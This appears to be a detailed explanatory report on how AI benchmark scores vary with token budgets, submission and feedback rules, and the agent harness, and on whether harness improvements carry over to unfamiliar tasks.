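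McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this rule mattered by rescoring the runs without feedback. Counting only the first or the last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it, but this can only apply to the last submission, since first submissions scored 12.7 points lower. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick one answer per task recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

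Allowing many submissions also gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, two stronger models rechecked a sample of decisions by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. It had accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, even 100 wrong submissions per question would produce a false success on at most about 5% of questions. The grader also rejected 12% of the correct answers, so the reported scores are probably a little low.

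### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can spend 10 million tokens on one long run or split them into ten runs of 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two using the same data, counting a task as solved if any run solved it:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Budget at which ten runs pull ahead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
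| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

An expert question takes few tokens to answer, so ten fresh starts soon do better than one long series of attempts, in which the model may be stuck on its first idea. A programming task takes a lot of reading and testing before the model has anything to submit, so if the budget is small, all ten runs end without a submission.

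The newest models benefited least from splitting the budget into shorter runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all scored lower with ten short runs than with one long run. They seem to have become better at recovering from mistakes within a run, so restarting helps them less.

The 28-point gain on HealthBench needs more caution because some of it may come from errors by the grader, GPT-4o-mini. An answer passed if it earned at least 0.38 of the available points, which was the median. In a sample where two stronger models agreed on the score, GPT-4o-mini's score was more than 0.2 too high for 17% of answers and more than 0.2 too low for 18%. The ten-run score keeps the best result, so one generous grade is enough for a pass. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they are balanced, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten runs.

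### Progress that a fixed budget hides

Suppose an older model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million, while a newer one scores 34% and 50%. The improvement is four points at the smaller budget and 18 at the larger one. Both results are correct, but someone who sees only the first will underestimate how much has changed.

On FrontierMath, scores for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while scores for later models generally kept rising as the budget grew. To find out how newer models had improved, McFadyen and colleagues separated three things: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two runs, how consistently it solved those tasks, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, including one of the hacking sets, and were more consistent on all but HealthBench. They needed fewer tokens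 on only four of the six, so most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

A fixed budget is particularly misleading when a benchmark contains tasks of very different lengths. AISI found that the tokens a system needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task billions. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that only the newest models could have finished.

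AISI measured how the token budget affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. On its hacking tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend across models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months used the smaller budget, so it probably understated the pace.

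These horizons come only from hacking tasks, where extra compute helps an unusual amount. Progress was also less uniform than the averages suggest, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the benchmark.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), emphasises that each additional token brings a smaller gain and that performance eventually levels off. If so, a budget beyond that point would be enough to test one model on one benchmark. But the next model may level off much later, as happened on FrontierMath, and the old budget will then be too small for it.

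### Reading a curve of score against compute

Reporting a curve of score against token budget avoids having to choose a single budget, and a tester can produce one without repeating the whole test at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task up to the maximum budget and recorded how many tokens had been used by the first correct submission. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by then. If four of five runs succeed, after 1, 2, 4 and 9 million tokens, and the fifth never does, the score is 40% at a budget of 3 million and 80% at 10 million. This assumes that a model with a smaller limit would have worked the same way until it reached that limit.

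Curves made like this never fall, because a later mistake doesn't cancel an earlier success. They show whether the system found a correct answer within the budget, not whether it would have submitted that answer. A curve for the submitted answer can fall, as the HealthBench results and the earlier voting examples show.

The end of the curve shows whether the test stopped too soon. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope there from the last doubling of the budget:

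slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log10(2)

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in the compute budget. If the last doubling raised the score from 60% to 61.5%, the slope is about 5 points. The curve counts as levelled off when the slope is below 1 point, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are lower bounds.

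Most of these charts use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each step to the right multiplies the budget. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that this can make progress look better than it is. AISI's hacking scores rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. If each doubling adds 3 points, going from 50% to 65% takes five doublings, or 32 times the tokens. The chart shows a straight line, even though each further point takes more tokens than the last.

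Increasing the budget can also become wasteful. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In a hypothetical example with 100 runs at each of three budgets, 5 runs succeed at $1 a run, so each success costs $20. At $4 a run, 40 succeed and the cost per success falls to $10. At $10 a run, 50 succeed and it rises back to $20. The middle budget is the best value, although the largest one gives a better idea of what the model can do.

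METR (2026), an organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, normally reports scores at a fixed level of spending. It considers this enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a fairly low level of spending, and less useful if they keep rising. Noam Brown goes further in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, arguing that single scores hide trends that matter for capability and safety. METR's condition seems the better guide to when a curve of scores at different budgets is worth the expense. On HealthBench, one score is enough, at least with this harness, but a tester has to run at least one large test to find that out.

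### Tokens, dollars, time, submissions and actions

Testers count tokens, the obvious unit for these curves, in different ways. The usual 64,000-token limit for Humanity's Last Exam covers only the tokens a model writes, while the study's 5 million also includes the tokens it reads. The difference is small for one short question, but in a long task the model rereads the growing conversation at every turn. This probably explains why going from 50 to 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro used about 34 times as many tokens, rather than five times as many. A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model, so equal token counts don't mean equal compute.

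Reporting compute in dollars lets readers compare models of different sizes, and customers care about what they spend. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the list price of Claude Opus 4.1 was $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, against $0.10 and $0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A run that reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would cost $22.50 with Opus and $0.14 with Flash. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better result. On a web-browsing test, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171.

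Dollars are an imperfect measure of compute because prices change while the computation stays the same. The o3 preview's costs on ARC-AGI-1, for example, are calculated from prices that OpenAI set later for another model. A dollar figure needs a date, and preferably the token counts, so that readers can recalculate it.

Time matters to users, but it depends on the hardware and how busy the provider is. Ten runs in parallel can finish as quickly as one but cost ten times as much. TerminalBench sets a time limit for each task, from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, so a model on a faster server can use more tokens. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting delay and memory use separately from the amount of work, because delay and memory use don't add up the way work does when several steps run at once.

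Submissions are easy to count, and their number matters a great deal when there is feedback. But the count measures effort poorly, since one answer may follow 96 tokens of reasoning and another 138,000. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which suits a test of how efficiently a player learns from experience but leaves out the thinking between actions.

None of these units fully accounts for the drafts that a provider's service may write and discard without showing the user. The bill gives some indication of this hidden work, but it also depends on how the provider sets its prices.

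### Official guidance

Published scores often come without this information. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards, that reported results on the seven benchmarks. Of these, 42 omitted the token budget, 34 the number of runs per task, and 28 the number of submissions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and accepted comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Its practices are preliminary and voluntary.

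*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. The document advises testers to report the reasoning effort and the provider, because providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It also recommends running each item several times, stating how the results are combined into one score, and giving a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval.

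Two of its other recommendations are relevant to disputes about harnesses. Scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to measure each model's best performance. Testers should tune those prompts and settings on tasks that they don't use for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls not keeping these tasks separate one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in this work.

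The guide leaves tests of agents to other documents and only briefly mentions the effect of larger budgets. It recommends reporting the settings behind a score, but not how the score changes with budget. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend reporting scores over a range of budgets, stating the rules for submission and feedback clearly, and comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

NIST's separate report on uncertainty, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks. It recommends statistical models that also estimate each question's difficulty and the sources of variation in scores. This matters because repeated runs reduce only some of the uncertainty. Five runs on the same 12 FrontierMath problems show fairly well how a model does on those problems, but a different set of 12 could move a score of 65% by up to about 27 points either way.

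### An example of a report entry

The following entry for Humanity's Last Exam uses the AISI study's numbers and averages six models, though a normal entry would describe only one. The scores, the maximum token count and the first uncertainty figure follow from the published results.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 100 questions, without multiple choice or tools |
| Model settings | High or extra-high reasoning effort, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call |
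| Harness | One simple shared harness, with compaction above 130,000 tokens |
| Budget | 5 million tokens per run, read and written, excluding the grader's |
| Submissions | Up to 999 per run |
| Feedback | None in one condition; right or wrong after each submission in the other |
| Selection rule | Any correct submission counts, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader |
| Stopping rule | Budget used up, or at least three equivalent answers in a row; with feedback, also the first correct answer |
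| Repeated runs | Five per question in each condition |
| Score | First submission about 24%; any submission about 33% without feedback and 50% with it |
| Gain above 64,000 tokens | 8.3 points without feedback, 15.5 with it |
| Cost | At most 2.5 billion tokens per model in each condition |
| Uncertainty | Up to about 10 points either way from the choice of questions; ±7.5 and ±12.3 on the two gains, from differences between models |

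Compute is measured in tokens because a dollar figure would require each model's prices on the day of the test. For scale, AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and always less than $60.

A company could truthfully announce 24%, 33% or 50% from this entry, all for the same models with the same budget. Only the 24% is a one-shot score. Reaching 33% requires using the answer key to pick out the correct submission, and reaching 50% also requires using it to decide when the model should try again.

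## How much of a score comes from the harness and how much from the model?

GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a harness can matter for one model, but not whether other models would gain as much. If they did, the ranking would stay the same. Testers check this by running several models with several harnesses on the same tasks. In most of the 2026 studies that did this, average scores with the best and worst harness differed by 4 to 10 points. That is enough to reorder models of similar ability, but much less than the gap between a small, cheap model and a frontier one.

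### Splitting a grid of scores

Suppose that models A and B each run with harnesses X and Y:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 45 | 56 | 50.5 |

Model B leads by ten points with harness X, but model A leads by eight with harness Y. A tester who used only one harness would report a clear winner without knowing that the other harness reverses the result.

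Each score in the grid is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is the model's average minus the overall average, so it is −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B. The harness effect, calculated the same way, is −5.5 for X and +5.5 for Y. Together they predict a score of 44.5 for A with X (50.5 − 0.5 − 5.5). The actual score is 40, so the interaction is −4.5 points. An interaction is positive when a model and a harness do better together than their averages predict, and negative when they do worse. Here it is either +4.5 or −4.5 points in every cell.

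To compare the parts, testers square each one and add up the squares over all four cells. The model part comes to 1 (4 × 0.5²), the harness part to 121 (4 × 5.5²) and the interaction to 81 (4 × 4.5²). The total is 203, so the model alone accounts for 0.5% of the variation, the harness alone for 60% and the interaction for 40%.

Swapping the models changes the score by eight or ten points with either harness, but the score rises with one harness and falls with the other. These changes almost cancel out in the averages, so the 0.5% doesn't mean that the models are interchangeable.

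Real grids also contain noise, because the same model and harness can score differently on a second run. Testers can measure this noise separately if they run each pair several times. With only one run per pair, they can't distinguish noise from interaction, and a lucky run looks like a good match between model and harness.

### The argument that the harness matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model when the models are close in ability. The paper's reason is that a model receives only the information the harness gives it, including any record of earlier steps. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but the harness determines how soon the model can detect a mistake and whether it can undo it.

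Zhang and colleagues' best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. It scored 45.9% with SEAL, a standardised harness, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. That 9.5-point gain is almost twice the 4.9-point range between the six leading models with SEAL. Zhang and colleagues take these figures from a leaderboard page by Morph, a software vendor. The comparison is also uneven, because only Opus was tested with its maker's harness. If the other five models gained as much from theirs, the order would stay the same.

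The largest gaps that Zhang and colleagues cite come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs the same models in several harnesses. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Sonnet led by 22 points with both harnesses, so a harness can halve a model's score without changing its ranking. OpenAI's o4-mini lost nearly 48 points, however, so its ranking could change. Zhang and colleagues also cite Epoch AI, a research organisation, which found differences between harnesses of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on the full SWE-bench Verified.

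Leaderboard entries differ in many ways at once, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They chose three models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard and ran each one twice with each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept the whole history and had no retries or checks. The improved harness summarised older steps, retried failed tool calls and returned clearer error messages. The full harness also checked the work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

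| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

If we split the variation in this grid as we did in the two-by-two example, the harness accounts for 88%, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%. The better harness didn't always cost more. The GPT-5.4 runs cost $34 with the minimal harness and $23 with the full one, while the GLM-5.1 runs rose from $13 to $21.

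Zhang and colleagues count six ranking reversals out of a possible nine, where a reversal means two models swap places between two harnesses. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts. The other three involve leads of 2 to 5 points on only 100 tasks.

The design also favours finding a large harness effect, because it tests models chosen for their similarity with harnesses built to differ. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of comparable ability and don't expect the same numbers elsewhere.

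### The harness card

Their proposed remedy is a "Harness Card", published with every score. It has seven headings, shown here with their own entries for the full harness:

| Heading | Entry for the full harness |
|---|---|
| Execution | Isolated container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | Only tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions and structured errors |
| Context | 32,000 tokens, with older steps summarised and the five most relevant ones retrieved |
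| Scheduling | Up to three attempts at a failed call, and a return of up to three checkpoints |
| Observability | Full logs, with the last ten checkpoints kept |
| Verification | Self-checks, validation of all output, detection of anomalies |
| Governance | A list of permitted tools |

Readers can learn from a card that two scores came from different harnesses, but not how much of the difference the harnesses caused. Zhang and colleagues therefore accept two designs for comparing models. Testers can give every model the same harness, as some leaderboards do, or run at least two models on each of at least two harnesses. In the second design, the task order, scoring and stopping rules must stay the same throughout.

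### Larger studies that favour the model

A much bigger experiment suggests instead that scores depend more on the model than on the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), Shi, Lin and colleagues ran eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, three times each. Every model ran with a shared harness, Terminus-2, and with its maker's own (Codex for GPT, Claude Code for Claude and Gemini CLI for Gemini). After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated that effects on scores varied by 45.1 points across models and 8.7 points across harnesses.

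The 45.1-point gap is between GPT-5 nano, a very small model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The three frontier models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored within 10.6 points of each other. Among those three, the harness mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

The analysis also leaves out interactions between model and harness, and nobody ran a Claude model in Codex or a GPT model in Claude Code. The 8.7 points are in effect GPT models' average gain from using Codex instead of Terminus-2. Claude models gained 4.2 points from Claude Code, and Gemini models gained 0.5 from Gemini CLI. This design can't show whether Codex is the best harness or GPT models work badly with Terminus-2.

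Shi and colleagues tested newer models on Harbor-Index, a selection of 82 difficult tasks from the same collection. GPT-5.5 scored 28.0% with Codex and 19.5% with Terminus-2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% with Claude Code and 15.9% with Terminus-2. GPT-5.5 scores higher when both models use their makers' harnesses and when both use Terminus-2. But a leaderboard that listed GPT-5.5 with Terminus-2 and Opus with Claude Code would put Opus ahead by one task.

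*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested every combination of five open-weight models and five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, with three runs each. On average across the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between runs for 18%. The shares varied a lot between kinds of task. For questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. In clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between runs accounted for 40%, slightly more than the model's 36%.

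In Wang and colleagues' tests on clinical calculations and patient histories, much of the harness's effect came from whether the agent gave an answer. For a single model, the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One harness, ZeroClaw, timed out in 50 of its 96 calculation runs with the model Qwen3.6.

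The largest comparison of harnesses is in *Harness-Bench* (2026), where Yao, Tan and colleagues tested seven harnesses with ten models on 274 workplace tasks. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 with the OpenCode harness and 25.9 with Goose.

Yao and colleagues looked for the cause in 261 of Qwen's runs with each harness. Qwen called tools that didn't exist 69 times with Goose, nearly always to read a file, and never with OpenCode. Goose has no tool for reading text files, and other models used the command line instead. The missing tool hurt Qwen badly and the other models very little, which is a clear interaction between harness and model.

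### Why the findings differ

The studies' findings about harnesses differ less than you would expect from their headlines. The next table compares the range of average scores across models with the range across harnesses. It includes *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), a small study of customer-service tasks by a different team from the one that produced the Harness Card.

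| Study | Models | Range across models (points) | Range across harnesses (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3, chosen as near-equals | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 8 strongest | 4.9 | 4.3 |
| Yao and colleagues | All 10 | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| Shi and colleagues | 8, from very small to frontier | 45.1 | 8.7 |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | 3 | 10.0 | 22.2 |

The range across harnesses is about 4 to 10 points in every row except the last, which rests on only 15 tasks. The range across models varies from 2 to 45 points, depending on which models the researchers included. In the Harness Card experiment, the harness range is 5.5 times the model range, nearly the inverse of the ratio in the Harbor result.

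The same benchmark can support either conclusion, depending on which models are included. Across all ten models in Harness-Bench, the model accounts for 51% of the variation in scores and the harness for 11%. Among only the eight strongest, the model's share falls to 31% and the harness's rises to 28%. The rest is interaction and noise, which can't be separated with only one run per model-harness pair. In MedicalHarness, leaving out two of the five models made the harness matter more than the model for patient histories.

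The two headline figures also use different units. Harbor's 5.2 is a ratio of ranges, while Zhang and colleagues report that the average variance across harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance across models. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so 7.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.8 in standard deviations. Wang and colleagues also prove that the interaction counts towards both variances, which pulls the ratio between them towards 1. In the two-by-two example, the ratio is only 2.5, even though the harness part is 121 times the model part.

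A comparison of good harnesses will also usually show a smaller harness effect than one that includes a deliberately bare harness. Zhang and colleagues included a harness that could not recover from a failed tool call, while Yao and colleagues compared seven finished products, five of which had overall averages within one point of each other.

Task length probably explains some of the rest. Harbor's 54 benchmarks include sets of expert questions that need few steps, which leaves the harness less to do. In MedicalHarness, the harness mattered most for patient histories too long to fit in the model's context. But none of these studies varied only task length.

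In small studies, noise can look like a harness effect. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues tested three models with four harnesses on 15 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers. GPT-4o scored 0.667 with one harness and 0.400 with another, a difference of four tasks. Its rank also changed, from a tie for first with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one harness to last under another.

The researchers then repeated one of the twelve combinations without changing anything, and Sonnet's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks changed from failure to success. With three of the four harnesses, the gap between the best and worst model was two tasks or fewer, so noise alone could have produced those rankings. The researchers therefore treat the results as rough estimates.

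### When a ranking can be trusted

A model's lead is trustworthy if it is larger than the noise and remains when the harness is changed to another reasonable one. On Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with six of the seven harnesses and was less than a point behind the winner with the seventh. That is good evidence that Sol was the strongest of the ten models on these tasks. The runner-up was much less consistent, with five different models coming second across the six harnesses where Sol won. A leaderboard using any one of those harnesses would have named a runner-up with no better claim to second place than several other models.

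Rankings of harnesses need the same care. Wang and colleagues looked for the best harness in each of 20 combinations of model and task type. Only two combinations had a winner whose lead over the runner-up was larger than the uncertainty from using a limited set of tasks.

As a stricter test, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some Harness-Bench tasks and then tested those choices on others. This raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points compared with using one harness for all models. Average scores, which give partial credit, hardly changed. So the advantage of the best pairings was partly real, but it was small for anyone who had already picked a good general harness.

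Testers can also check statistically whether a ranking depends on the harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, committed in advance to such a test on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The test compares two statistical models of the results, one with a separate effect for each pairing of model and harness and one without. If including the pairings improves the fit no more than chance would, there is little reason to expect a different ranking with another of the tested harnesses. Otherwise, the ranking applies only to the harness used to produce it, though it is still useful to people who plan to use that harness.

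A stable ranking or tie is also weak evidence about the models if the harness performs the task. ComtradeBench, a test built by members of Zhang and Motaali's team, asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. Its original harness handled retries, duplicates and submission itself. On the published leaderboard, two frontier models scored 97.5 each, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

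In a later test on one task, seven models submitted exactly the same data with this harness. With the bare harness, which left those decisions to the models, four still got everything right, GPT-4o's accuracy score fell to 0.4, and the other two scored zero. But the bare harness also required the models to write out every record, which made the task harder in a separate way. In related tests, Llama-3.3-70B collected about 83% of the records when the harness wrote the file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write the file itself.

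## Do gains from a harness carry over to unfamiliar tasks?

Gains from better memory and from code execution usually carry over to unfamiliar tasks. But when a developer writes fixes after studying particular failures, the gains often shrink on new tasks and sometimes turn into losses.

Researchers test whether gains carry over by freezing a harness and running it on tasks that had no influence on its design. A driving instructor who knows the test route can warn a pupil about every awkward junction on it. The pupil may well pass, but driving through another town would better test whether they can drive. Similarly, a gain that persists on unfamiliar tasks can't come from the designer's knowledge of those tasks, so it is better evidence of general ability than one that disappears.

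### Models that revise their own harness

In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models write their own harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. Each model started with some documentation, a way to call itself and a general coding tool, and wrote a program to play the games. It could then revise the program twice, each time using detailed records of the program's play on five development games. The researchers ran all three versions on those five games and on 20 other public games that had provided no feedback. They tested seven models, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, and ran the process from scratch three times for each of the nine configurations, producing 27 series of harnesses.

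They define the harness adaptation gap as

gap = improvement on development games − improvement on held-out games

where both improvements count from the first version. If two revisions raise the development score from 30% to 40% and the held-out score from 30% to 33%, the gap is 7 points. A positive gap means that the development games exaggerate how much the harness has improved.

The first versions of the harnesses scored about the same on the development games (26.1%) and the held-out games (24.5%). On average, the two revisions added 8.4 points on the development games and 2.8 on the held-out games. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points, and 12 of the 27 harnesses got worse, so the study doesn't establish that revising helped on new games.

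The interval for the gap, 1.8 to 9.8 points, excludes zero, but the size of the gap depends heavily on one development game, r11l. Without that game, the gap falls to 3.0 points. Individual results are also noisy. Ten runs of one unchanged harness on the 20 held-out games scored between 43.4% and 55.4%.

The models could have kept an earlier version, but they never did. Even the smallest revision added or removed 84 lines of code. If the researchers had used whichever version scored best on the development games, the held-out gain would have been 4.5 points, and only five harnesses would have got worse. They thought of this rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a fresh test. Still, the result suggests that some of the damage came from replacing a good harness with an untested one.

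In one series, GPT-5.6 Sol replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and a short notebook. Over two revisions, its held-out score fell from 44.0% to 22.0%, and the cost per game fell from $31 to $7. Other things changed at the same time, but losing the conversation plausibly lowered the score, because Sol also did badly with the official harness that discarded its reasoning.

Harnesses that people helped to design have scored much higher with some of the same models. Claude Opus 5's own harnesses averaged 40.0% on the held-out games after two revisions, while Tycho, one of the human-assisted harnesses, scored 100% at the same reasoning effort. But Tycho's developers chose its final design using all 25 public games, so its score doesn't show how well the harness would transfer to unfamiliar ones.

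### Fixing failures without breaking successes

Several automated methods improve a harness by running it, studying the failures and editing it, a process called harness evolution. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one of these methods, Meta-Harness, to evolve a coding harness on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They then tested it on DeepSWE, a different programming benchmark, and found that the evolution had lowered the success rate there from 73.2% to 69.0%.

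A new harness can fix some failures and break some successes, so

net gain = (1 − p) × r − p × q

where p is the success rate with the old harness, r is the share of its failures that the new one fixes, and q is the share of its successes that the new one breaks. When p is 73.2%, there are almost three times as many successes to break as failures to fix. The new harness helps only if q is less than about 37% of r. At a success rate of 95%, q would have to be less than about 5% of r. This is one reason why a harness that helps a weak model can hurt a strong one.

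Meta-Harness gained 12.7 points from fixed failures and lost 16.8 from broken successes. Xia and colleagues' own method, TransHarness, gained 13.0 and lost only 9.7, so it differed mainly in doing less damage. (Some tasks would change from failure to success, or the reverse, even if the harness stayed the same.)

TransHarness compares a successful and a failed run of the same task and uses the difference to derive a check and a condition for when to apply it. For example, after the tests pass, the harness might prompt the model to review the task's requirements. The method discards checks that would fire in nearly every run and those that depend on the original task's solution. With three models, each in two harnesses, it raised scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. Both benchmarks involve working with code and a command line, as the source tasks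 did, so these results are evidence of transfer between related kinds of work.

Separating general advice from benchmark-specific advice also seems to help. *Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved harnesses on two secure programming benchmarks and loaded only their general parts when switching from one benchmark to the other. Scores rose from 42.9 to 57.1 on one and from 46.7 to 70.0 on the other, while Meta-Harness lowered both scores. Gains can also carry over to another model. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), a harness evolved with GPT-5.4 raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on held-out coding tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%, though the starting point was a bare command line.

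### Revising the harness or trying the task again

Evolving a harness requires many runs, which the system could instead use to attempt the tasks directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these uses of the same budget in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, using Terminal-Bench 2.1 with five attempts or rounds per task. The table gives averages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

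| Method | Final answer correct, no tests available | At least one of five attempts correct, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated refinement of the solution | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One harness, evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness, revised for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the original harness scored about 68%. Evolving one harness for all tasks ranked last in both columns. When tests were available, it produced more correct answers than a single attempt, but so did trying five times.

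The researchers then evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the original harness and the evolved one.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite result on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared repeated refinement using a fixed harness with a system that could change its harness as it played, and gave each approach 2,000 actions.

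| Model | Fixed harness | Model can revise its memory | Model can also revise skills and tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1% | 25.9% | 38.2% |

On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, revising the harness raised Opus's average from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves less to gain, because models already do well there and a command line is enough for most of the tasks they can solve. In a new game, by contrast, the model has to learn how the game works and gets feedback along the way.

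The system revised its harness on the same game that determined its score, so these gains are not transfer in the sense of the driving test. Terra's score on tr87 rose from 11.8% to 100%, but its tools for tr87 may not work on another game. The opportunity to build such tools did carry over from game to game. The system that revised its harness may also have used more compute, because the budget counted actions and not tokens.

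### One agent for three kinds of task

A more demanding test is to run the same agent on different kinds of task. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, used an agent based on OpenAI's Codex to play ARC-AGI-3, solve text-based labyrinths in AGI Maze and do command-line work in Terminal-Bench. The agent's code, prompts and tools stayed the same, and each benchmark supplied its own task description.

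Rodionov compared two versions that differ in one instruction. The baseline tells the model to continue until it has completed the task. The "stop-and-report" version tells it to continue only while it can proceed confidently, and to stop and report any problem or uncertainty. Nobody reads the report, but a simple script reminds the model of its goal, suggests rereading the task description, and tells it to carry on.

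This change raised the average score on ARC-AGI-3 in all four combinations of model and reasoning effort. Rodionov had developed it on ARC-AGI-3, so AGI Maze is the better test of transfer. There it raised the average in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 5.2 points, and lowered it by 0.2 in the other. On Terminal-Bench, its effect ranged from −1.5 to +2.2 points, with no clear direction.

Rodionov also ran an agent specialised for ARC-AGI-3. It organises observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a script to restart lost games. It contains no rules or solutions for particular games. The table shows scores on the public games, followed in brackets by the number of weighted tokens used, in millions.

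| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop-and-report | Stop-and-report with scripted restarts | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% (9.4) | 34.9% (14.2) | 45.9% (42.2) | 53.2% (64.1) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% (16.1) | 52.4% (20.2) | 61.4% (45.5) | 71.1% (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% (16.3) | 77.3% (16.6) | 84.6% (18.4) | 92.2% (27.0) |
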